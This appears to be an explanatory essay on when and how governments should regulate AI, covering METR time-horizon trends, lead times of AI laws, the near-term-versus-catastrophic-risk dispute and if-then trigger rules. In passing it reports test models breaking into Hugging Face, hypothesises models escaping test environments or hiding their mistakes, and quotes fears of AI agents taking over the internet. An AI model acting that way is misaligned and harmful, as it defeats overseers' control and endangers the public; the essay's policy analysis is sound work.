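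METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its estimates for individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's estimated horizon 2.3 times too high or too low.

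It is also unclear how far the trend applies outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI is easier to train in these fields because computers can check answers automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's work with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how AI performs inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

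Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to that forecast, although the new tasks make the two hard to compare.

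AI companies expect AI to speed up its own development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but cautions that overall progress will probably be slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggest. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI capable of designing its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

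METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to slow down.

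Warnings from people who sell the product deserve some scepticism. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) noted that Anthropic issued its June warning days after filing confidentially to go public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company really wanted to slow down. Even so, METR's measurements don't depend on whether Amodei is sincere, and a company that exaggerates how powerful its models are could still be right that progress is fast.

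These figures measure time horizons on software tasks, so they do not give the model a median date for catastrophe. Forecasts of catastrophe are also hard to convert into a median. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. If the risk is a constant 10 percent per decade, the median is about 66 years, and a rule delayed by two years needs to be only 1.02 times as effective to make up for the delay. But Hubinger's estimate could also mean that the catastrophe will probably never happen, but would come soon if it did. If the median in those cases is five years, the delayed rule needs to be 1.32 times as effective.

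### How long AI rules take

The argument against waiting also depends on how quickly governments can act. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years. They give no measurements, but governments' existing AI rules provide some.

| Rule | Starting point | Duties began or are due | Years |
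|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on high-risk uses such as hiring | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6.6 |
| EU duties on models with systemic risk | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | August 2025 | 4.3 |
| Colorado rules on automated decisions | First bill introduced, April 2024 | January 2027 | 2.7 |
| California's SB 53 | SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | January 2026 | 1.9 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 |
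| China's interim measures for generative AI | Draft published, April 2023 | August 2023 | 0.3 |

These lead times depend on the starting date chosen. The EU's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the 4.3 years overstates how long those rules took. Counting from the failed bill in California makes sense because SB 53 descends from it, but SB 53 alone took about a year. The four months in China show that an agency can move very fast if it doesn't need a legislature's approval, but not how long it would take to pass a law or build a laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities.

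If an American state finishes its near-term rules before starting on frontier models, two years is a realistic estimate of the delay. It may even be too low, since Colorado will have spent 2.7 years bringing its rules on automated decisions into force. In the 1.9 years between SB 1047 being introduced and SB 53 taking effect, a time horizon doubling every 3.6 months would grow about 80-fold. A bill drafted at the start of such a period may describe models that are long out of date by the end.

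Waiting for a clear warning works only if the warning comes before the catastrophe by at least the time it takes to make a rule. If Amodei is right about 6 to 12 months, an ordinary American statute started after the warning will probably come too late, and the government would have to rely on powers it already has.

### The case for waiting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, each of which has its own limits. Factories took roughly 40 years to gain the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are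 dangerous adopt AI slowly, for good reasons.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, fast progress on METR's tasks doesn't mean dangerous uses will spread equally fast, and governments will have time to learn from smaller failures. They recommend making society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against hacking wherever the attacks come from. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

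The argument that slow adoption leaves time to regulate works well for harms that depend on widespread use, such as those from putting AI in charge of hospitals or power grids, but less well for hacking. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so no customer had to adopt them first. Theft of a model's weights doesn't depend on adoption either. Slow adoption can also leave defenders behind, because a hospital that takes years to update its software is easier to attack with a model released last month.

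Regulating too early is also risky, because rules can quickly become outdated. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 US law on digital music recorders, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They also point to SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, a threshold that only a new bill could have changed. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

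The DeepSeek example is a good argument against fixing a cost threshold in a statute. It is weaker evidence against acting early, since such a threshold would still have covered many expensive American models. The cost of a final training run also excludes spending on earlier experiments. A law that misses some dangerous models can still be better than no law, as long as legislators can fix it and don't treat it as a reason to stop legislating.

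A third reason for patience is that society may respond on its own as the dangers become visible. In his 2023 essay *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett criticises stories in which the world ignores AI risk until it is too late. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI as one sign that society would treat the problem with close to the care it deserved, though he didn't think people should relax.

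Events since then have partly supported Barnett. The EU, California and New York have all adopted rules for frontier models without waiting for a catastrophe. But President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, so early attention didn't guarantee lasting policy. Governments also have to hear about the warnings, and California's law probably would not have required Anthropic to report the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026.

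### How much evidence to ask for

Much of this disagreement is about how much evidence governments should have before they regulate. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, called this an "evidence dilemma". Acting on limited evidence may produce useless or unnecessary rules, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared for a risk that emerges quickly. This is the Collingridge dilemma applied to a technology that can change greatly while a study is being done.

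In 2024 a group of prominent AI researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and Arvind Narayanan, called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They wanted researchers to work out how AI adds to existing risks, including whether a model helps an attacker more than a search engine does. That comparison is a sensible test of whether a rule would prevent any harm, because a law that withholds information from chatbot users does little good if they can find it in a library.

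In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is essential, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Familiar, easily measured harms leave more evidence than new or diffuse ones. Companies also decide what to reveal about their own products. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s both used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

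Casper and colleagues conclude that the first rules should produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering models with the government, having outsiders assess risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. The historical comparison is imperfect because by the 1960s scientists already had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. Evidence about loss of control is much thinner, so someone who asks for more of it isn't necessarily stalling.

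METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and publishing it could worsen the race between developers. But legislators who wait for public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development could be waiting for information that companies have good reasons never to publish. If companies had to report it confidentially to a government agency, legislators would not need to wait for its publication.

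The experts whom Governor Newsom convened endorsed evidence-based policy in their 2025 report on frontier AI policy, but they counted simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that had already happened. They were unsure whether the people warning of the most extreme risks were right, but said that if so, the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious.

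People disagree less about gathering evidence than about what to do while it comes in. A bad rule can be costly, and legislatures are often slow to repeal one, but it can be replaced, as Colorado did with its discrimination act before anyone had to comply with it. No government can reverse an extinction or recall a copied model. This difference is a reason to act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is irreversible and the rule is easy to undo. It is a much weaker reason to impose heavy, permanent restrictions based on the same evidence.

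### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality* tries to avoid the choice between acting too early and too late. Winter and Bullock, who work at the legal research group LawAI, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend heavily on becoming able to regulate well. Their argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years.
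2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or what the best way to manage them will be.
3. A technology this powerful, with military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock recommend requiring companies to report on their models, with independent audits to follow. They would also protect whistleblowers, improve the security of model weights and raise government pay to attract experts. They say Congress should not override state AI laws before it has a federal policy to replace them. They think these steps would cost companies little. For example, under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent the government an email every few months.

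The 2016 White House officials also wanted to build capacity first, but they expected to build it mainly by dealing with present harms. Winter and Bullock would build it around frontier models. Staff would learn to test the systems that might cause a catastrophe, so they wouldn't have to rely on skills carrying over from auditing hiring software.

They expect the objection that regulators with new tools will look for reasons to use them. They reply that their proposals mostly provide information and staff, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. They also left out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. As an example, they cite a dispute in which, they argue, the US Department of War appeared to misuse wartime and national security powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

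It is harder to accept Winter and Bullock's argument that governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on preparation, even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money spent on a given measure is wasted. Even if a government can borrow the money, legislative time and the supply of experts are limited. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If political capital is limited, preparation has to compete with other uses of it.

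Without emergency powers, an agency with excellent information could discover that an AI model is dangerous but be legally unable to stop its release. It would then have to ask a legislature for that power, and the delay would begin when there was least time for one. In the model, if preparation cuts a two-year delay to half a year, the break-even factor at a two-year median falls from 2 to 1.19. That reduction depends on having the legal power to act as well as the information. Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators could write rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met. However, their aim is to keep rules flexible as the technology changes, and a regulator would still need the legal authority to write them.

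## Whether attention to one agenda takes from the other

Preparing for catastrophic risk uses money, experts and legislative time that could go to near-term harms. Many AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as bias and loss of privacy, think that even talking about catastrophe takes attention away from those harms. A few people who worry about catastrophes think that talking about near-term harms takes attention away from catastrophic risk. If either side is right, pursuing one agenda sets the other back, and the order in which a government takes them up matters even more.

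### The distraction claim and its mirror

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The following month, a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2023) quotes and criticises the editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar*.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main reasons in the editorial. The first is that talk of doomsday feeds a race between countries to build AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru doubted the sincerity of people who put large sums into AI companies and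 then warned that the technology might end humanity. David Thorstad added in 2024 that politicians could use existential risk to distract from their failure to deal with present problems.

The claim is strongest when it does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a committee has time for one hearing on AI and invites the heads of the leading companies, who sincerely describe a danger some years off. The committee may then spend its effort on that danger and never hear from a rejected job applicant or the victim of a deepfake. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide well-documented harms in this way.

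The UK House of Lords has accepted the claim. It called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

The opposite claim is that work on near-term issues takes attention from catastrophic risk. A governor who has signed several popular bills on deepfakes can tell voters that the state is dealing with AI, and may feel less pressure to sign a harder bill on frontier models. Governor Newsom signed 17 narrow bills in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, but there is no evidence that signing them made the veto easier.

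Few people openly claim the reverse, that near-term issues take attention from catastrophic risk. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, expected each side to accuse the other of taking all the attention, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The nearest equivalent from AI safety was the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that being replaced by a more capable intelligence is a more serious threat than bias, and Hinton added that bias needed urgent action. Häggström's own sympathies are mostly with AI safety. The lack of complaints also doesn't show that near-term issues take nothing from catastrophic risk, because people who think they are winning the contest for attention have less reason to complain about it.

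### How talk could lead to inaction

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction claim as a formal argument with two premises. One is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- more hype about AI and more investment in it
- executives who dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation
- companies that steer public discussion towards future risks
- political leaders who aim their bills at AI that doesn't exist yet

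The other premise is that these effects distract from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have a lot of influence on AI policy, but they also had it in tobacco and energy, where they played risks down. Political leaders kept working on present harms, for example through California's deepfake laws. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible.

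Their reply is weakest on motives. They argue that scaring the public would be risky for a company because frightened people demand regulation. But a company could benefit from talk of distant danger and still fight any binding rule about it. The industry's lobbying against SB 1047 is consistent with that, but it is equally consistent with executives sincerely fearing a catastrophe and thinking SB 1047 was a bad bill. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development.

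Whatever the motives, talk of catastrophe leads to neglect of present harms only if three things are true:

1. The talk draws attention to catastrophic risk.
2. Attention is limited enough that present harms then get less of it.
3. Less attention to present harms means less action on them.

The claim that one agenda takes attention from the other can be made in either direction. Most of the dispute is about whether attention is limited. Häggström describes two possibilities. The two fields may share a fixed pool of attention and money, so that whatever one gains the other loses. Or interest in one field may make people care more about AI's effects in general, which enlarges the pool so that both can gain.

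If the share of attention going to catastrophe rises from *s* to *s′*, total attention must grow by a factor of (1 − s) ÷ (1 − s′) for present harms to get as much as before. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories a month on the dangers of AI, ten of them about catastrophe and the rest about present harms. If catastrophe's share rises to 30 percent, the papers need about 129 stories a month to keep 90 on present harms. News coverage can easily grow that much when a company releases a striking new model. With the same shift in shares, a committee with six free days for AI hearings would need almost two more, which it may not have. We can therefore infer little about legislative time or agency staff from evidence about public attention.

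### Public attention and money

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Later studies also asked how likely and how serious the harms would be.

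The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the 0.12 increase could easily be due to chance. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

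One exception came in the second study, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for testing many hypotheses, this result narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third study was larger and found no such drop.

These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. But the main questions asked people to rate each harm separately, so they could give both kinds a ten, whereas a legislator with one hearing to schedule has to choose. The experiments also tested the effect of reading five headlines in one sitting, while the critics were concerned about how months of coverage affect people in power. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore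 goes too far when it cites Hoes and Gilardi as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes made a more careful claim in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

Häggström cites a separate 2023 experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics problems. This is consistent with total attention growing, at least for opinions.

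Catastrophic risk may also get less news coverage than critics of the focus on it suppose. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news from many countries, found that societal risks were the most covered category of AI risk and existential risks were near the bottom. But less frequent coverage can still have more influence, since officials are more likely to notice a front-page warning from a Nobel laureate than a passing mention on page 20.

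Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy and campaign organisations, similarly report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings of catastrophe have trouble drawing lasting attention, so they are unlikely to take much of it from other issues. People who fear a catastrophe would also have a practical reason to campaign on near-term harms.

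Häggström draws on a 2023 review by Grunewald, as do Swoboda and colleagues. Grunewald examined searches, funding and policy after the surge of warnings that spring. Google searches for AI ethics organisations and their leading advocates mostly held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of the same size in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

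The Algorithmic Justice League also did well with donors. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave it a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023 the foundation gave it a three-year grant of $1.33 million, almost four times as much per year.

These trends are hard to interpret because ChatGPT had just made AI famous, and interest in every aspect of it was rising. Nobody can observe how much AI ethics groups would have gained without the warnings about extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so donors may have largely decided on some of the 2023 funding before the warnings. The figures rule out a collapse in support for work on present harms, but the general growth could hide a smaller loss.

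### Hearings, laws and staff

Legislative time is scarcer than public interest, and there is less evidence on whether the two agendas compete for it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings lasted 15 hours in total and had 21 witnesses. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. The titles of the other four were more general, and none of the six titles mentioned catastrophe.

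The hearing titles don't show how senators divided the 15 hours, and they could have spent most of a general hearing on "rules for artificial intelligence" discussing extinction. Leach focuses more on the witnesses, who overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and argues that the industry's account of AI made some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. This supports the part of the Nature editorial's complaint about company voices dominating, though companies can dominate a hearing by promising prosperity as easily as by warning of catastrophe.

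Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The reports consistently emphasised benefits over risks, and their discussion of risks tended to be brief and vague. If that reflects how state officials spend their time, each risk agenda may be losing more attention to hopes of economic growth than to the other agenda.

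States also kept passing AI laws when warnings about extinction were most prominent. Migineishvili and colleagues count one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Most state AI laws deal with near-term harms, so this growth is evidence against a strong distraction effect in state legislatures. Migineishvili and colleagues also cite research by Parinandi and colleagues, who found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. This is consistent with attention leading to action, although states that already wanted such laws may have been more likely to set up a committee.

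One agenda is more likely to crowd out the other in Congress than in California's legislature. Congress passes so few laws that a bill on frontier models and a bill on deepfakes could plausibly compete to be among them. California's legislature passes far more, and in its 2025 session it sent Newsom both SB 53 and the chatbot law SB 243.

Agency staffing is a different kind of limit. The two agendas mostly need different specialists, so assigning an employment lawyer to discrimination doesn't take staff from biosecurity. But the agendas do compete for hiring money, for the few people who understand AI well enough to work on either, and for senior officials' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction in its review of Hoes and Gilardi's work, and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. Answering them would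 require records of how agencies assigned staff before and after 2023.

Even if work on catastrophic risk takes some time from near-term harms, it may be worth it. Price's principle, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. By that standard, the editors of Nature would have needed great confidence to dismiss the danger, and Price thinks they could not have had the expertise to justify that confidence.

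The principle explains why catastrophic risk deserves some attention, but it doesn't determine how a government with 20 AI specialists should divide them between the two agendas, since that also depends on what the specialists could achieve. Price favours handling the two agendas together, and notes that Sætra and Danaher have made similar points. They recommend borrowing from corporate risk management. A chemical company's managers plan for spills this year and also for the possibility that its whole business will become unviable in a few decades, without treating either as a distraction. The comparison works less well for AI, because managers can usually agree on a rough probability for each risk, while the two sides in AI policy disagree about those probabilities. Some critics also regard scoring risks as political in itself.

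### Whether the safety push covered too much

A government could have enough attention for both agendas and still fail by putting too many issues into one effort. In *The AI Trilemma*, a February 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Sebastian Elbaum and Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations argue that the push for AI safety in 2023 and 2024 failed partly for this reason. President Biden's executive order did range from fraud, bias and job losses to frontier models.

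A broad bill can be harder to pass because each provision may attract opponents. Suppose each provision independently has a 5 percent chance of attracting an opponent strong enough to stop the whole bill. A bill with one provision then survives 95 percent of the time, a bill with ten about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰), and a bill with 20 about 36 percent. But provisions also attract supporters. A civil rights group, for example, has much more reason to defend a law that covers both discrimination and pathogens than one that covers only pathogens.

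Executive orders need no votes, but breadth could still hurt them by giving a new president more reasons to revoke them. A president who dislikes an order's provisions on discrimination can revoke the whole order, including its provisions on frontier models. A separate order on frontier models might have survived when President Trump revoked Biden's order, though Trump could have revoked it just as easily, and his administration treated Biden's AI policies in general as barriers to innovation.

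Mallaby gave a different explanation, a lack of political will, in an interview recorded in June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*. In this account, the Biden team saw the danger early but settled for voluntary commitments, Congress did not want to go further, and the Trump administration then undid what had been done. Mallaby would prefer a federal agency that must test frontier models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines. That proposal is narrow, like the essay's. But if political will was lacking, a narrower push in 2023 would probably have failed too.

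The retreat from AI safety also extended well beyond the United States. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes how policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, after international meetings in 2023 and 2024 had focused on safety. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the G7 countries' statement on AI that year focused on benefits and opportunities and did not contain the word "safety". The breadth of an American executive order can't easily explain a shift in so many countries. Britain's 2023 summit, the first of those meetings, concentrated on catastrophic risk, and its narrow focus did not keep the subject on the agenda for long.

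Comparing individual measures gives a rough test of the argument.

| Measure | Harms covered | Duties on companies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Both agendas | Mostly light | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Both agendas | Heavy | Frontier duties began on time, the EU postponed the high-risk ones |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Discrimination | Heavy | Legislators replaced it before any duty began |
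| California's SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | Heavy | Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Light | In force since January 2026 |

The EU passed a law covering both near-term and catastrophic harms, while Colorado's act and SB 1047 each covered only one kind and neither survived. The two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, are the most useful comparison because the same senator wrote both and both dealt only with catastrophic risk. SB 53, which imposed lighter duties, became law. It also benefited from an expert report and another year of public debate, so the lighter duties may not be the only reason it succeeded.

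The rules that stalled in the EU and Colorado covered far more organisations than the frontier rules that started on time. A law that covers several harms but few companies could therefore be easier to put into effect than one that covers a single harm across the whole economy.

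## Rules that serve both agendas and rules that wait for a trigger

Governments may not have to decide whether to address near-term AI harms or catastrophic risk first. They can adopt measures that help with both. They can also pass a trigger rule, which becomes law now but imposes duties only once a stated condition is met, such as a model reaching a dangerous capability.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

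People can support the same rule for different reasons without settling their deeper disagreement. Constitutional lawyers call this an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, countries that would never have agreed on where rights come from still agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends this approach for AI policy. It suits urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon.

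Disinformation is one of the AI examples. People who worry about the next election and people who think a misinformed society would handle a catastrophe badly can both support rules against AI-generated propaganda. Their agreement would make the rules easier to pass, but it wouldn't help the rules survive a challenge in a US court.

Stix and Maas assume that a united group has much more influence on governments than a divided one. They point to scientists who campaigned together against anti-ballistic missile systems and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, may have lost influence through a public quarrel in 2003. A few chosen cases can show that unity sometimes helps, but not how often.

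These agreements can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out their limits. The parties may also agree only on wording. Stix and Maas give the example "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which everyone can accept because it doesn't require anyone to do anything. "Transparency" also requires nothing until someone decides who must disclose what to whom.

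### Five shared measures

Both agendas have a use for the five measures below, but they often need different versions.

| Measure | Near-term harms | Catastrophic risk | Where the designs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tells people that software influenced a decision about them | Shows how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities | Notices to individuals, or published reports on models |
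| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns across many small harms | Reveals single near misses | Public totals, or fast confidential reports |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers staff who reveal bias or harm to users | Covers staff who reveal that a developer ignored dangerous test results | Ordinary regulators, or officials cleared to handle secrets |
| Outside audits | Check past decisions for discrimination | Check unreleased models and their safeguards | Access to employers' records, or to the models themselves |
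| Government testing | Checks products in wide use | Looks for the worst a model can do | Ordinary computers, or secure facilities |

The designs differ most for incident reporting. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 100 of its 10 million young users each year. Each family sees only one case, so a regulator can find the pattern only by collecting them all. These reports can come in every few months, and publishing the totals lets parents and researchers compare products. By contrast, if a model breaks out of a test environment, a single report is enough to justify action. That report has to arrive within days, and it may contain details that would help an attacker.

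Anthropic (2026) designed its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal mainly for the US federal government, around catastrophic risk. Developers would report critical incidents to an agency within 15 days. The agency would share the reports with other federal bodies and national laboratories, but the reports would be exempt from public records laws. People who study chatbot harms would learn nothing from this system. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, favour reporting to government, industry and civil society. One office could handle reporting to all three by running a public channel and a confidential one.

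The definition of an incident matters as much as who receives the report. Anthropic's proposal defines reportable loss of control as narrowly as the state laws do, so it probably would not have required the company to report the three break-ins it disclosed a month later.

A published model specification, which sets out how a developer wants its model to behave, comes closest of any disclosure to serving both agendas unchanged. A parent could use it to check whether the company intended what a chatbot told a child, and a safety researcher could do the same for a model that hid its mistakes. Most disclosures have a narrower audience. A rejected job applicant, for example, needs a notice about one decision, not an account of how the developer tests for biological weapons risks.

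Whistleblower protection can serve both agendas fairly easily, since a law doesn't need to list specific dangers to protect anyone who reports a serious threat to the public. In audits of both hiring software and frontier models, a company may look for the most lenient auditor. Anthropic's suggested remedies would work for either kind of audit, and include licensing auditors, pooling funding so that auditors don't depend on the companies they check, and randomly assigning highly rated auditors in high-stakes cases.

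Government testing capacity is the hardest to share between the two agendas, because so little of what is built for one is useful for the other. If one agency tested for both near-term harms and catastrophic risks, people who care mostly about near-term harms would have good reason to ask for a fixed share of its budget.

Sharing rules between the two agendas therefore saves legislators more time than it saves specialists. One statute can create the reporting office, the auditor licences and the whistleblower protection, but staff still have to do separate work for each agenda.

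### How a trigger rule works

Measures that serve only the catastrophic-risk agenda, such as strong security for model weights, can't win support in this way. They are also expensive, and many people doubt that the danger justifies the expense yet. A trigger rule delays the expense until a model is dangerous enough to justify it.

Holden Karnofsky, who earlier developed the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness, calls these rules if-then commitments. In Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky works through one on chemical and biological weapons. It has four steps:

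1. Name a capability. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. With the model's help, this person would have a substantial chance, such as more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
2. Set a test that shows whether a model has the capability or is close to it.
3. Fix the duty that follows. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't do this must not release or even keep the model.
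4. Say who decides. A company can judge its own results, or the rule can give that job to outside auditors or a regulator.

The ideal test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build and release a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers can get close by having novices carry out the hardest steps in a laboratory with a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, and turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. Most tests in 2024 were quick ones like these. They are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

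Karnofsky argues that people who expect the capability soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can accept the same rule, because the doubters expect the rule to cost little beyond the tests. This is a good argument, but the compromise relies on disagreement about timing, so it becomes harder to reach as the capability gets closer. In 2024 Karnofsky thought even the best models were not close. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had written in a post on its safety policy that it could no longer make a strong argument that its models posed a low biological risk. A company in that position would expect a new trigger rule to cost it money immediately, and might oppose it as hard as any other rule.

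Karnofsky also thinks triggers are a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents, as most near-term harms do. For catastrophic risk, their main advantage is speed. If the rule is already law when a model reaches the threshold, the government doesn't have to wait for a new statute, which can take two years in the US.

### From a test result to a legal duty

Suppose a statute adopts Karnofsky's 10 percent threshold and requires a laboratory trial with a harmless substitute for a pathogen. In the trial, 100 novices use the model and 100 have only a search engine. Six succeed with the model and one without it.

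Six percent is below the 10 percent threshold, but with only 100 people in the group, the true rate could be as high as about 11.5 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. Whether the duty begins therefore depends on who has the burden of proof under the statute. If the regulator must show that the rate is above 10 percent, the duty does not begin. If the developer must show that the rate is below 10 percent, it does, and the developer would have needed four or fewer successes to avoid it.

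The comparison with the search-engine group is also uncertain, because a gap at least this large in the model's favour would turn up about 6 percent of the time even if the model made no difference.

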